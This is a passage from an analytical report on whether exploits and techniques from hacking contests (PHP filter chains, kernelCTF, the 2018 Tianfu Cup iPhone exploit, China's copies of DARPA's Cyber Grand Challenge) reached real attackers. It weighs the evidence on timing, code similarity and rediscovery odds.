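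In October 2022, the security company Synacktiv released a public tool that automatically builds the chain of filters used in this method. In *PHP filters chain*, Matasse (2022) explains that the company's researchers had got Laravel, a popular framework for building websites, to load a file of their choice but could not yet make it run their code. A colleague told them about filter chains, and they found loknop's write-up, but the method in it could not produce all the characters they needed. HackTricks, a public collection of hacking methods, listed more conversions, but some of them damaged the text that earlier steps had built. Synacktiv tested the conversions, added others, and removed the need to know the name of a file on the server. Laravel's developers decided not to change their code, because they thought the fault lay with websites that trusted data from visitors.

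Players soon brought Synacktiv's tool back into contests. In a write-up on CTFtime, a website that collects contest solutions, a player describes using it to add the word "FREE" to the start of a protected file, because the target would open only files that began with that word. The player didn't have to work out the conversions, which had taken loknop a long time to find by trial and error. A tool like this can help weaker players catch up without watching better ones play.

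On 5 December 2023, a group called Nex Team reported a flaw in Backup Migration, a plugin with more than 90,000 installations for websites that use the publishing software WordPress. The flaw let an outsider control which file the plugin loaded. The security company Wordfence received the report and paid Nex Team $2,751, according to its *Critical Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution Found in Backup Migration Plugin* (2023). The plugin's makers released a patch on 6 December, a few hours after they got the details. About six weeks later, Rapid7 (2024) announced that Metasploit, its widely used public attack toolkit, now included an exploit for the flaw. The exploit used a PHP filter chain, and Nex Team was among its credited authors.

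The technical match is strong. The Metasploit exploit has the technique in its name, and the flaw's entry in GCVE (2023), a public vulnerability database, links to Matasse's article, which credits loknop. The technique took about two years to get from the contest to an attack toolkit. This case fits well with Cary and Benincasa's claim that others can copy a shorter route to the same goal. Defenders also benefited, since Nex Team reported the flaw and the software's makers fixed it before the exploit entered Metasploit. But attackers could still use the technique on other programs with the same kind of mistake.

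Less is known about what criminals or spies did with the method. Shadowserver, an organisation that runs decoy computers to observe attacks, recorded attempts to exploit the plugin's flaw from 16 December 2023, ten days after the patch and more than a month before Rapid7's announcement. GCVE gives this evidence a confidence of 70 percent and doesn't say which technique the attackers used. According to GCVE, the flaw is also not on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. The attempts are evidence that somebody wanted to use the flaw, but not that a contest write-up made it possible.

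The hxp contest probably caused the two ideas to be combined sooner, though how much sooner is unknown. Both were public by 2018, but as far as loknop and Matasse knew, nobody had published the combination in the three years before the contest. The organisers had blocked the known solutions, which gave players a reason to look for it. Smeets and Slayton could reasonably reply that someone else would have combined the ideas eventually, since both were already public.

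### Google's kernelCTF

Google's kernelCTF publishes complete exploits as well as the methods behind them. Since 2023, it has paid researchers to break into machines running the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system used by most servers and by Android phones. A researcher takes a flag to prove that the attack worked. After the kernel's developers fix the flaw, kernelCTF adds the exploit and an explanation to a public collection.

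The programme has helped defenders. In 2023, Google reported that 60 percent of the entries to kernelCTF's predecessor had attacked io_uring, a kernel feature that speeds up reading and writing data. Google responded by turning the feature off on its own servers and in ChromeOS, its laptop operating system. That protected those machines against the flaws used in the entries and any that nobody had found yet.

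Attackers can read the collection too, and many owners of Linux machines are slow to update. Reusing an exploit from it may still take work, because most public kernel exploits target one version. The published explanation makes that work easier because it includes the reason for each step.

The Linux flaw CVE-2024-1086 shows how hard it is to tell whether attackers learned from a published exploit. In March 2024, about two months after the fix, a researcher released an exploit that worked on kernelCTF's machines, with a long explanation. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers had used. The attackers may have copied the exploit, or they may have studied the patch and written their own.

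Few researchers have followed a technique for months or years after a contest. Nunes and colleagues could count shared attacks because they had all the traffic from one event, and nobody has a similar record of the whole internet. Filter chains would be a good technique to trace because requests containing them should be easy to recognise in old server logs. Matasse's example was about 14 kilobytes long, more than some web servers accept by default, and consisted mostly of character set names. If such requests were absent before loknop's write-up and common soon after it, that would be much better evidence that attackers learn from contests than the publication of a write-up or a tool.

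## Whether contest exploits have reached state attackers

An exploit for one flaw is easier to trace than a general technique like the PHP filter chain, because an investigator who obtains the attackers' code can compare it with the contestant's. The best-documented comparison concerns an iPhone exploit that won the top prize at the first Tianfu Cup, in November 2018. US officials believe it went from the contest to Chinese intelligence, which used it to spy on Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China's far west. The hacker who wrote it denies any involvement. The Google researchers who analyzed the attackers' code did not know how the attackers had learned of the flaws they used.

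### The iPhone attack from the first Tianfu Cup

On 17 November 2018, Qixun Zhao of the Chinese security firm Qihoo 360 won $200,000 for taking full control of an iPhone X. The attack only required the phone's owner to open a web page. It used one flaw in the Safari browser and another in the kernel of iOS, the phone's operating system, according to a message from Zhao's company reproduced in iClarified's *Hacker Releases iPhone Remote Jailbreak PoC for iOS 12.0* (2019). The browser flaw let Zhao run his own code inside Safari's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the phone. The kernel flaw, which he named Chaos, then let him take over the phone.

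Brandon Azad, who worked for Google's bug-hunting team Project Zero, reported the same kernel flaw to Apple on 6 December, 19 days after the contest. Apple released a fix to all users on 22 January 2019 and credited both men with the discovery in its security notes (Apple, 2019).

Early in 2019, another Google team found a small collection of hacked websites that attacked every iPhone that visited them. Beer (2019), also of Project Zero, estimated that the sites had thousands of visitors a week. A successful attack installed a program that could copy the owner's messages and photos and report the phone's location in real time. The team collected five separate exploit chains, which together covered almost every version of iOS from 10 to 12. The newest chain used Zhao's kernel flaw. In *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5*, Beer called this a "three way collision" between the attackers, Azad and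 Zhao, which suggests that each found the flaw separately.

Google named neither the victims nor the attackers when it published its analysis in August 2019. Journalists soon reported that the targets were Uyghurs and blamed China, according to a summary in Schneier on Security's *Massive iPhone Hack Targets Uyghurs*. Apple partly confirmed the reports in *A message about iOS security* (2019), which said the attack affected fewer than a dozen websites, all with content related to the Uyghur community. Apple did not say who was responsible.

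In May 2021, MIT Technology Review reported that US surveillance had independently detected Zhao's exploit being used against Uyghurs, according to a long extract in Slashdot's *How China Turned a Prize-Winning iPhone Hack Against the Uyghurs*. The magazine said American officials collected the attackers' code, found that it matched Zhao's exploit, and concluded that somebody had quickly handed the exploit to Chinese intelligence after the contest. Apple and Google declined to comment.

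Zhao strongly denied involvement when the magazine contacted him, according to a passage quoted in Techdirt's *Chinese Government's Hacker Competition Is Being Used To Find Exploits To Wield* (2021). He said he couldn't remember who had obtained the exploit code, and at first suggested that the attackers had probably used it "after the patch release".

### Who could have had the exploit in November

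Several people with ties to the Chinese state could have obtained Zhao's exploit within days. The police may have received it under the 2018 reporting rule. Zhao worked for Qihoo 360, whose founder, Zhou Hongyi, wanted such work to stay in China. Uren notes that the Tianfu Cup's sponsors included Topsec, a security firm that investigators have linked to the 2015 breach of the American health insurer Anthem. Threatpost pointed out that Chinese law also requires people and companies to help the intelligence agencies when asked, so the exploit could have been handed over without Zhao's involvement or knowledge. His poor memory of who had the code is compatible with innocence, but it leaves that question, the most important one, unanswered.

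Access alone doesn't show that anybody passed the exploit on. Somebody seems to have told Apple too, since Apple credited Zhao. Azad (2019) found the fix in a test version of iOS released by 19 December, 13 days after his own report. He thought this far too fast for Apple and suspected that another party had reported the flaw before him. If that party was Zhao or the contest's organisers, the Tianfu Cup informed the maker, as Pwn2Own does. Officials could still have used the exploit while Apple prepared the patch.

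### Whether the attackers used it before the patch

Zhao's work was not public until 23 January 2019, the day after Apple's patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hacker Demos Jailbreak of iOS on iPhone X* reported that he then published a demonstration program for the kernel flaw and a detailed explanation of how to exploit it, but held back the finished exploit. Anyone who used the flaw against Uyghurs after that date could have learned it from the internet, while earlier attackers either had a private source or had found it independently.

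| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 October 2018 | Apple releases iOS 12.1, the last version that the attackers' previous kernel exploit supports |
| 17 November 2018 | Zhao wins at the Tianfu Cup |
| 5 December 2018 | Apple releases iOS 12.1.1, which closes the attackers' existing way in through Safari |
| 6 December 2018 | Azad reports the kernel flaw to Apple |
| 19 December 2018 | A test version of iOS already contains the fix |
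| 22 January 2019 | Apple releases the fix to all users |
| 23 January 2019 | Zhao publishes his demonstration program |
| 1 February 2019 | Google tells Apple about two other flaws in the attackers' code, both still unpatched |
| 7 February 2019 | Apple fixes those two flaws |

Threatpost wrote that Google and Apple had both documented use of the exploit before the January patch, and Techdirt called Zhao's suggestion untrue. Google's and Apple's own accounts are less definite. The attackers' exploit worked on every version of iOS up to the last one before the patch, but that would be expected whether they wrote it in December or at the end of January. The two flaws that Google found still unpatched belonged to the older chain.

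Apple said the attacks had lasted "roughly two months", but it gave no dates and was discussing flaws it had fixed in February. MIT Technology Review took this to mean the time between the contest and the January patch. Counting back two months from Apple's February fix would put the start in early December. Either way, the hacked sites were attacking visitors before 22 January, but Apple didn't say which exploit they were using then.

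Attackers who copied the exploit late would have had enough time, though not much. In *machswap ios 12 kernel exploit* (sparkes.zone, 2019), an independent researcher describes building a working exploit for the flaw in just under two days at the end of January, with help from three friends. The attackers were at least as capable. They had been using new flaws with an existing set of tools for some time, and Groß (2019), who analysed their browser exploits for Project Zero, thought that swapping in a new flaw would take only a few days.

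It would have been odd, however, for the attackers to wait for Zhao's publication and copy from it. Beer (2019), in *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 4*, found that their previous chain worked only up to iOS 12.1, even though Apple had not yet fixed the two main flaws it used. The attackers needed a new way in through Safari after 5 December, but they could have kept the rest of the chain. Waiting would have left them unable to attack an up-to-date iPhone for seven weeks while they held kernel-level flaws that still worked. They would then have built a new exploit around a flaw Apple had just fixed.

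The attackers' behaviour makes more sense if they already had Zhao's flaw in December or early January and saw no reason to keep the older exploit up to date. Beer suggested that they abandoned a chain that still worked because the new one, which needed one flaw instead of several, was probably far more reliable. That reliability would be much less useful to an attacker once the flaw no longer worked on updated phones.

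Version numbers are an imperfect guide to dates, because an attacker can write an exploit for an old version long after its release to catch people who haven't updated. Google and Apple disagreed about how long the group had been attacking iPhones. Beer inferred from the range of iOS versions that it had been at least two years, whereas Apple insisted on two months. For many of the browser exploits, Groß couldn't tell whether the group had started using them before or after Apple shipped a fix. The group probably did use the exploit before the January patch, but Google's analysis doesn't establish this.

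The officials' account would settle the matter if outsiders could check it, but they cannot, and one detail fits badly with the public record. According to MIT Technology Review, the American warning led Apple to prioritise a difficult fix for the Tianfu flaw. That fix was in testing by 19 December, so a warning that prompted it must have come within about a month of the contest. However, the hurried repair that Apple described was the February one, which it said it had finished ten days after learning of the problem. The magazine may have confused the two repairs. Even if the officials are wrong about this detail, they could still be right that the attackers had the exploit early.

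### What the two exploits had in common

The kernel flaw involved vouchers, small records that iOS programs can pass to one another. The kernel counts how many parts of the system are using each voucher and frees its memory when the count reaches zero. One function lowered the count once too often, so the kernel could free a voucher that was still in use. An attacker who then put other data in the freed memory could make the kernel treat that data as a voucher.

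To control what ends up in that memory, an attacker first surrounds the target with thousands of other vouchers. This is awkward because when a program asks for a voucher identical to an existing one, the kernel returns the existing one.

Zhao got around the problem by using a special kind of voucher that the kernel creates anew for every request, and Beer found that the attackers had done the same, with identical settings in their request. Azad started from the same flaw but stored a different number in each voucher, which shows that a skilled researcher can choose another way. But Zhao and the attackers may have had only a few sensible options for this single choice, and nobody has estimated how often experts would choose the same one.

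The independent researcher's exploit uses the same special vouchers with the same settings, and it creates exactly as many vouchers on each side of the target as the attackers' exploit does. He published his explanation in April 2019, four months before Google described the attackers' code, so he cannot have taken these details from Google. The simplest explanation is that both he and the attackers worked from Zhao's demonstration program or explanation. However, the quantities are round numbers in the notation programmers use, so that part of the match could be chance.

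If both did work from Zhao's material, the technical match is good evidence that the attackers had it, but does not show when they got it. A person who downloaded the demonstration on 23 January and a spy who received it privately in November could have produced the same exploit. The case for a leak therefore depends heavily on the timing. Threatpost reports that Zhao told MIT Technology Review his exploit shared code with those of other exploit writers, so he and the attackers may instead have borrowed from the same person.

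The browser halves of the two attacks do not match. Tenable's *Apple iOS 12.1.3 Security Updates Address Multiple Vulnerabilities* identifies the browser flaw that Zhao reportedly used, which is not among the flaws Groß identified in the attackers' seven browser exploits. For the newest chain, the attackers put a different Safari flaw into their existing browser exploit. They also returned to methods from their earlier chains in the later stages of the kernel attack. MIT Technology Review wrote that Apple and the US government considered the Tianfu hack and the Uyghur hack "one and the same", but that can be true only of the kernel part. If somebody did give the attackers Zhao's complete attack, they did not use the browser half.

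Google's comparison was also limited because Beer compared the attackers' code with the demonstration Zhao had published, not with the finished exploit, which Zhao had kept to himself. US officials may have had more to compare, but they haven't explained how they would have obtained the contest version.

### The odds of a coincidence

The attackers might simply have found the flaw themselves. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7 percent a year, and with discoveries spread evenly, the chance that somebody would find a typical flaw in the 66 days between the contest and the patch is:

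1 − (1 − 0.057)^(66/365) ≈ 0.011

That is about 1 percent. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris estimate a much higher annual rate, 15 to 20 percent. With that rate, the same calculation gives about 3 to 4 percent. Taken alone, these figures make coincidence look unlikely.

But Azad had already reported the same flaw independently, only 19 days after the contest. At RAND's rate, the chance that anybody would find a typical flaw within 19 days is about 0.3 percent, and at the higher rates it is about 1 percent. Either Azad was very lucky or this flaw was much easier to find than most.

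The flaw was probably easy to find. Apple had added the faulty function to iOS in 2014 as part of an unfinished feature, and Beer believes it never worked. A developer who used it normally would have crashed the phone immediately. Azad and Zhao both came across the flaw while examining the same neighbouring function, and Azad wrote that he wouldn't be surprised if it had been "broadly known" before Apple fixed it. Zhao wrote that as soon as he saw the code, he could tell nobody had reviewed it properly.

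A modest change in the assumed difficulty changes the result a great deal. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that somebody would find this particular flaw in any period of 19 days. The chance over 66 days would then be:

1 − (1 − 0.10)^(66/19) ≈ 0.31

The 10 percent figure is only an illustration, but it is not unreasonably high for a flaw that one outsider did find in that time. With odds of nearly one in three, the calculation is no longer strong evidence against coincidence.

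RAND's rate also covers discovery by any outsider, and the attackers were only one group, which makes coincidence less likely. But they could have found the flaw at any time in the four years before the contest, which makes it more likely. They probably didn't have a finished exploit for it long before November 2018, because they were still using the older, less reliable chain on iOS 12.1, which came out on 30 October.

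Azad's quick discovery weakens only the argument from rarity. Coincidence is still a poor explanation for why the attackers made the same design choice as Zhao and why they seem to have switched to the flaw within weeks of his winning with it. A leak from the contest, or from somebody close to Zhao, explains both more easily and is more probable, and the officials' conclusion adds some weight to it. But the public evidence would not prove a leak to a sceptic, who could reasonably point to a flaw that was easy to find, a small circle of iPhone hackers and shared code.

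Even if there was a leak, it is not clear that it mattered much. The attackers had already built four other chains, and two of the flaws in them remained unpatched until February. They needed only a new browser flaw to continue without Zhao's help. This fits fairly well with Smeets's view that such operations would go ahead by other means, though a more reliable exploit may have let the attackers into more phones.

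The group could also have learned from sources other than contests. Four of the seven browser exploits used flaws, or close variants of flaws, that one Google researcher had reported to Apple. In one exploit, the code that triggered the flaw was almost identical to the test in Google's bug report. A group that copied so freely from defenders would have been willing to copy from a contestant too, but it evidently had plenty of other material.

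### Weaker evidence from China

People in the Chinese hacking industry thought such leaks were normal. In leaked chats from i-Soon, a company that carries out espionage on contract, employees discussed exploits from the Tianfu Cup. Uren reports that they believed the exploits reached contractors through the provincial branches of the security agencies. This is better evidence than an outsider's suspicion, because i-Soon's staff worked in the business that would have received the exploits and were not writing for the public. Still, they may have been repeating rumours about what better-connected competitors were getting, and their belief is not tied to a named exploit that anyone could compare with a later attack. Such an arrangement would make a leak in 2018 more plausible but would not confirm one.

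In the Hong Kong case of 2021, attackers targeted visitors to pro-democracy websites with a flaw that researchers had presented at a conference, not a contest. Uren treats this and the attack on Uyghurs as the two known examples of hackers exploiting a flaw soon after its disclosure at a contest or conference. He points out that both sets of victims belong to what the Chinese Communist Party calls the "Five Poisons", along with Tibetans, Taiwanese and the Falun Gong religious movement. The choice of victims supports the idea that a state was behind both attacks. But people at a conference talk can learn about a flaw directly, so the attackers wouldn't have needed the presenters or officials to pass it to them secretly. The case is good evidence that state-linked hackers pay attention to public demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that governments take exploits from contests.

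The 2023 Zhujian Cup raises a different suspicion, because its students promised to delete data and backdoors. If the target was real, as Cary and Benincasa suspect, the contest was itself an attack, and no exploit needed to pass from it to a state attacker afterwards. The organisers would have gained access to somebody's network and possibly its data, even if the students used no new method. The promise also has more innocent explanations. A university with defence ties might have put confidential material on a practice network, or copied the pledge from paperwork for authorised tests of real systems. No victim has come forward, and without one the pledge is only a reason to investigate.

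Suspicions about two other university contests are based on the people and computers connected to them. Scott Henderson, an analyst at the security firm FireEye Mandiant, told Threatpost that his colleagues had seen infrastructure from a Chinese hacking contest with possible connections to the group Hurricane Panda, also called Black Vine. He described connections of this kind as "tangential". The contest he described resembles one that Southeast University in Nanjing held with Topsec, which later sponsored the Tianfu Cup. The anonymous group Intrusion Truth alleged that a professor in Hainan with links to front companies for state hackers had run a university contest and sought new ways to crack passwords.

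These connections suggest that contest organisers and state hackers knew one another. Recruitment would explain that at least as well as the theft of exploits, since an intelligence service that wants to hire students has good reason to attend their contests. No one has identified an exploit in either case that appeared first at the contest and then in an attack.

### Contests outside China

The hackers spying on Uyghurs may also have used a flaw from Pwn2Own, an open Western contest, in the same attack. Groß thought the last of their Safari flaws could be one that the team Fluoroacetate had shown at Mobile Pwn2Own in 2018. If he is right, the hackers combined that flaw with a kernel flaw from a closed Chinese contest.

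This case doesn't prove that a technique spread from Pwn2Own, because the attackers could have learned about the browser flaw in other ways. Safari's engine, WebKit, is open source, and its developers appear to have added the fix to the public code on 16 November 2018. iPhone users received it on 22 January, 67 days later. Until then, anyone who read the fixed code could work out the flaw and use it to attack iPhones. Groß thinks the group probably did this with at least some of its browser flaws. Another researcher, Linus Henze, also published an exploit for the flaw, and Apple's notes suggest that a separate team at Qihoo 360 may have found it too.

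If attackers learned of the flaw from the public code, the problem was how the fix reached users. The contest's organisers reported the flaw to Apple as they were supposed to, but the fix was then public for two months before iPhone owners received it. Groß notes that Microsoft kept security fixes for its open-source engine private until users had them, and that Mozilla held its fixes back until shortly before a release.

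The SharePoint flaws from Pwn2Own in 2025 are another possible case from outside China, with similar rival explanations. Both Pwn2Own cases lack a comparison like the one Beer made between Zhao's code and the attackers'. If the attackers' code matched something that only the contestant, the organiser and the maker had seen, that would be much stronger evidence of a leak than a shared flaw.

The concentration of cases in China probably reflects a real difference in practice. Chinese police can claim dangerous flaws found at contests, whereas Pwn2Own passes its flaws to the product's maker. A Western intelligence agency that wants an exploit can buy one from a company such as Vupen. An exploit taken from Pwn2Own would rely on a flaw that the maker was already repairing.

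But the record also depends on what researchers chose to study. Cary and Benincasa set out to study Chinese contests, and the American officials who described the Tianfu case had no reason to discuss their own government's sources of exploits. Google got its evidence because the attackers mistakenly left their code on websites where a search team could collect all five chains. Beer called the campaign a failure for the attackers and thought there were almost certainly others not yet seen. A careful agency that used a contest exploit against a few people would leave far less evidence, whichever country it worked for.

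Future Chinese cases may also be harder to detect. Uren reports that the 2023 Tianfu Cup shifted from Western products towards Chinese ones, which China's security services would need to hack in order to monitor people within the country. Google and Apple found the 2018 attack because it targeted iPhones. They would be much less likely to notice an attack on Chinese software inside China.

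## How the Cyber Grand Challenge was copied in China

China's copies of the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's 2016 contest for machines only, are better documented than any leak from the Tianfu Cup, because a contest needs a venue and invited teams, while an exploit can pass between groups in secret. Chinese organisers copied the idea, the format and even the look of the stage. It is much less certain that they also gained machines that could break into real systems.

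### What the seven machines did

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* records that 104 teams registered in 2014 and 28 reached the qualifying round. Seven machines competed in the final in Las Vegas on 4 August 2016, playing 96 rounds in just over nine hours, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*. Each machine had to keep a set of unfamiliar programs running, patch its own copies and prove that it could attack its rivals' copies.

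Shoshitaishvili and colleagues write that their cyber reasoning system, Mechanical Phish, began with fuzzing, which means running a program repeatedly with slightly altered inputs until one causes a crash. The fuzzer kept any input that reached a new part of the program and altered it further.

Fuzzing gets stuck when a program requires one particular value. If a program continues only when it receives the right four-byte number, a random guess has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of being correct. Mechanical Phish got past such checks with symbolic execution, which treats the input as a set of unknowns, works out the equations they must satisfy for the program to reach a given point, and solves them to find the right number. Because the method is slow, the team used it only to look for new branches off the paths the fuzzer had already found.

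To turn a crash into an exploit, Mechanical Phish retraced the crash symbolically to see which parts of the input had ended up somewhere dangerous. It then added the attacker's aims to the resulting equations and used a solver to look for an input that satisfied them all. This worked only for a short list of crash types that the team had prepared for, and the machine had no method for steering a program into a suitable state before triggering a flaw, as human attackers often do. It still exploited 15 of the contest's 82 programs, while its nearest rival exploited 11.

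To patch a program, Mechanical Phish mostly added general protections instead of repairing a particular flaw. It also made programs run faster, to offset the slowdown from the protections. The team hid backdoors in its patches, as some DEF CON players did nine years later. It also added instructions that froze common analysis tools, and one of these instructions froze the organisers' display.

The machines followed rules that their makers had written in advance. None of them used machine learning, according to *Robot Hacking Games* (Cary, CSET, 2021).

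### Why an idle machine could have come third

fuzyll (2016), in *the only winning move*, pieced together the scoring from DARPA's documents. For each program in each round, a machine received:

100 × availability × security × evaluation

Availability ranged from 0 to 1 and fell if the program was slow, broken or offline. Security was 2 if no rival had a working attack on the machine's copy and 1 if one did. Evaluation rose from 1 towards 2 as the machine's own attacks succeeded against more rivals. A perfect machine would have scored 400 points per program. A machine that did nothing would have scored 200 while no rival had a working attack and 100 once one did.

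fuzyll added up all 96 rounds and found that an idle machine would have scored 258,500 points, enough for third place and $750,000. The winner, Mayhem, scored 270,042 out of a possible 568,800. fuzyll's estimate may be too high, because some exploits that failed against patched rivals might have worked on a machine that never patched. But Shoshitaishvili and colleagues estimated 255,678, which would also have taken third.

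A machine lost a round of defence points whenever it patched a program by installing a new version. The Shellphish team calculated that Mechanical Phish would have won if it had patched only the programs it had found an exploit for. Mayhem benefited from the same rule by accident. It broke down partway through and stopped finding new exploits, but it kept its lead by running the programs it already had. In fuzyll's round-by-round figures, Mayhem's scores from about round 40 onwards are almost the same as those of the imaginary idle machine.

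The results showed how immature the technology was. At least one influential official in China was more impressed by what happened next.

### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of that year's DEF CON CTF had built their final in the same format so that the winning machine, Mayhem, could play against people. Mike Walker, who ran the Cyber Grand Challenge, expected Mayhem to come last and told DARPA that any other result "would be shocking".

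Mayhem finished last of 15 teams, with 72,047 points to 73,368 for the team above it and 113,555 for the winners, PPP (Legitimate Business Syndicate, 2016). Cary reports that it was ahead of two of the human teams for part of the first ten hours. The narrow gap between Mayhem and the next team probably overstates how well it played, because a team playing under the rules of the machine contest would have collected points just for keeping its programs running.

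Shellphish was the only team that had qualified for both events, so it let Mechanical Phish play alongside its human members. The machine used the players' interactions with a program as starting points for its own search, and reached flaws deep in the program that it could not have found alone. According to Shoshitaishvili and colleagues, the machine found more than half of the combined team's vulnerabilities this way. The figure is the team's own and has no detailed breakdown, but it suggests that the technology was more useful for assisting people than for replacing them.

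### What Chinese officials saw in the contest

Cary found that Chinese policy publications and industry magazines began following the Cyber Grand Challenge in 2014. That year, Xi Jinping declared that China should become a "cyber powerhouse", a deliberately vague phrase that officials then had to turn into technical goals.

One of those officials was Xu Guibao, a senior manager at a think tank under China's industry ministry and the lead author of a government plan for AI. Cary thinks that three events shaped his views. In early 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five. That summer, Mayhem briefly led two human teams but finished last. Xu called its performance the "AlphaGo incident in the field of cybersecurity", which overstated its success. In 2017, WannaCry damaged computers in China and elsewhere.

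In a 2017 article on the lessons of American work on automated attack and defence, Xu urged China to speed up the development of "autonomous repair and offensive and defensive robots", by which he meant cyber reasoning systems. Cary believes the Communist Party took up this advice in its national AI plan that year, but officials could have written the sentence he quotes without reading Xu, since it only calls for more research on AI and cybersecurity.

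Other people in China had acted sooner. According to CyberScoop's *Huawei tried to acquire technology from the winners*, China held a machine-against-machine contest focused on attack in January 2017. A person familiar with the planning said the Cyber Grand Challenge had inspired it. If that is right, Chinese organisers were already copying DARPA months before the WannaCry attack, which Cary counts among Xu's influences. Xu's article is good evidence of what officials hoped to gain from the technology, but less so of why the contests began.

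Anyone could learn how the American contest worked from public sources. DARPA broadcast the final and released the machines' code as planned, partly to encourage "parallel competition". MIT Lincoln Laboratory offers the contest's tools and data free in a public archive, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, to anyone who wants to hold a similar event. Li, a member of disekt, one of the seven finalist teams, explained the contest's methods in a talk, *CGC Super Challenge*, at China's ISC Internet Security Conference on 17 August 2016, 13 days after the final. A training website for CTF players now reproduces part of the talk.

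### The first Robot Hacking Game

In September 2017, 22 teams met in Wuhan for the first International Robot Hacking Game. Their machines had to find, exploit and patch vulnerabilities, as DARPA's finalists had done, although the scoring and structure were different. The teams also decorated their server racks with the same mixture of lights, coloured trim and logos seen on stage in Las Vegas. The decoration is strong evidence of direct copying because it had no technical purpose. Two countries would be unlikely to choose it independently, even if they might independently decide to test automated hacking.

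The supervisors Cary lists were quite different from DARPA. They were the 13th Bureau of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, the internet regulator and the education ministry. The bureau's involvement is hard to interpret because some of its regional offices take part in hacking operations, but it also looks after the security of government networks. The education ministry's involvement may point to a more ordinary interest in training.

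Three of the 22 teams came from abroad, one each from the United States, Russia and Ukraine. The winning team came from the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese army. Cary writes that it beat a Cyber Grand Challenge finalist, which would be impressive only 13 months after the original contest. But the American team, from the University of California, Riverside, played under a name that no entrant in DARPA's contest had used. Cary explains in his notes that he inferred the connection from the CV of a faculty member who had taken part in the DARPA event and probably led the team in Wuhan. DARPA's three prizewinning teams did not compete, so the result shows that a Chinese military university could build a machine good enough to win such a contest, but not that it had caught up with Mayhem.

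Another Chinese team reportedly entered open-source code that a Cyber Grand Challenge participant had published, "hoped for the best", in Cary's words, and lost. The story comes from a single anonymous interview and is uncertain, but it is plausible because Shellphish had released its system, Mechanical Phish, for anyone to download. If true, it suggests that the released code was not enough to win. Shellphish had needed a dozen people and about three months of hard work to make the system's parts run together without human help, and a team that didn't understand those parts would have struggled to adapt them to a contest with different rules.

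### From a spectacle to a military programme

By 2021, China had held at least seven Robot Hacking Games, or at least a dozen counting preliminary rounds. In 2019, a Chinese journal on civil-military cooperation had promoted the format as a new standard type of contest, alongside ordinary CTFs. After the first game, the contests had no foreign teams and were no longer called "international".

Prizes at the Chinese contests were small because government policy discouraged large payments at contests with official organisers. They were around $50,000, compared with the $2 million DARPA paid its winner. Cary thinks the contests attracted strong entrants anyway because the Party had made the technology a priority. Party committees inside universities and companies could press their institutions to take part, and an institution that could help but refused would have been in an awkward position.

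The army's role grew quickly. The intelligence ministry's bureau and the education ministry had managed the first three games. In 2019, the game moved to the Qiang Wang Cup, under the internet regulator and the army's Information Engineering University, which was then part of the military force responsible for hacking operations. In 2021, a state laboratory ran another game at a contest called the Zongheng Cup. Cary says the army's weapons-development department administers this laboratory, but he inferred this from the affiliations that three of its researchers gave in a 2015 paper and from what was known about their other institute, so the evidence of army involvement is weaker for 2021 than for 2019.

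The Zongheng Cup also changed the format by pitting teams of two people and an automated system against one another. Shellphish had tried a similar partnership at DEF CON in 2016, and DARPA was funding research on the same idea. This resemblance is much weaker evidence of copying than the decorated racks, because anyone who had seen the machines fail without human help would have thought of adding people.

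China's police ministry had adopted the format by 2024. Cary and Benincasa report that the ministry's Wangding Cup included a Robot Hacking Game in which contestants used AI to find and exploit vulnerabilities. Schneier wrote in 2022 that most entrants in the Chinese contests were "certainly" using machine learning by then, but he inferred this from the general progress of the field, since few details of the contests had reached other countries.

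### Why DARPA stopped

DARPA, meanwhile, did not hold a second Cyber Grand Challenge. Schneier found this inexplicable, and *The Hacker Mind Podcast*, from ForAllSecure, which built Mayhem, asked why self-driving cars had received three challenges and automated security only one. Cary reasonably explains that DARPA uses such events to start a field and see what is possible at the time, then leaves the work to ordinary research programmes. It divided the technology among separate programmes, including one for patching and one for cooperation between people and machines. In Cary's view, researchers therefore lost the public event that had given them a reason to assemble complete systems.

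In 2021 he urged the United States to consider public contests again, with prizes large enough to turn the winners into businesses. DARPA returned to the format with the AI Cyber Challenge. Government Executive's *DARPA edges closer to using AI to expose cyber vulnerabilities* (2024) reported that the security of open-source software had become a key concern for the Biden administration at the time. The AI Cyber Challenge ended in 2025, nine years after the Cyber Grand Challenge.

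The United States had the original design, the best machines and the people who had built them, but it let the contest lapse. China had a copy of the design and a political reason to repeat the contest. This fits Smeets's emphasis on organisation better than the idea that the design alone gave China a new capability.

### Code, machines and people

CyberScoop reported that the Chinese technology company Huawei had downloaded the open-source framework that the American team Shellphish offered to everyone. Giovanni Vigna, a member of the team, said many companies used angr, its program for analysing software, and thought Huawei was among them. These accounts are good evidence that Huawei had access to the code, but they don't show what it wanted the code for, since a maker of phones and network equipment has plenty of its own software to check.

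Huawei also tried to obtain technology that was not public. Someone who claimed to represent it contacted ForAllSecure, whose chief executive, David Brumley, said the company ignored the approach. A researcher from another team said a similar conversation "really went nowhere". DARPA had not told contestants to avoid foreign buyers. The attempts suggest that Huawei wanted more than the public material, but there is no sign that it obtained the additional technology.

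A complete machine would matter much more than a framework. As of 2021, there was no public evidence that the Chinese armed forces were using one. Cary wrote that nobody had yet built a tool that could find, exploit and patch flaws, and expected the parts to improve one at a time. The same was broadly true in the United States. The Defense Department had signed a contract to use Mayhem, but organisations mostly used such systems to find flaws, because they didn't trust them to install patches and most exploits still needed human work.

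Cary expected Chinese state hackers to adopt the technology when it was ready, mainly because of the Tianfu Cup case. But an exploit that already works against iPhones is ready to use, while Walker had warned that machines like Mechanical Phish still needed a huge amount of engineering. Even if the Tianfu leak happened, it is weak evidence of how quickly an army could start using a cyber reasoning system.

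The most likely lasting gain is people who know how to build and run these machines. Training them was an official aim of every Robot Hacking Game. Cary points out that experienced operators can diagnose a system when it fails. He doesn't identify anyone who went from a game to a military hacking unit, so it is reasonable to expect that these skills reach the military, but this hasn't been documented.

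### Evidence since 2021

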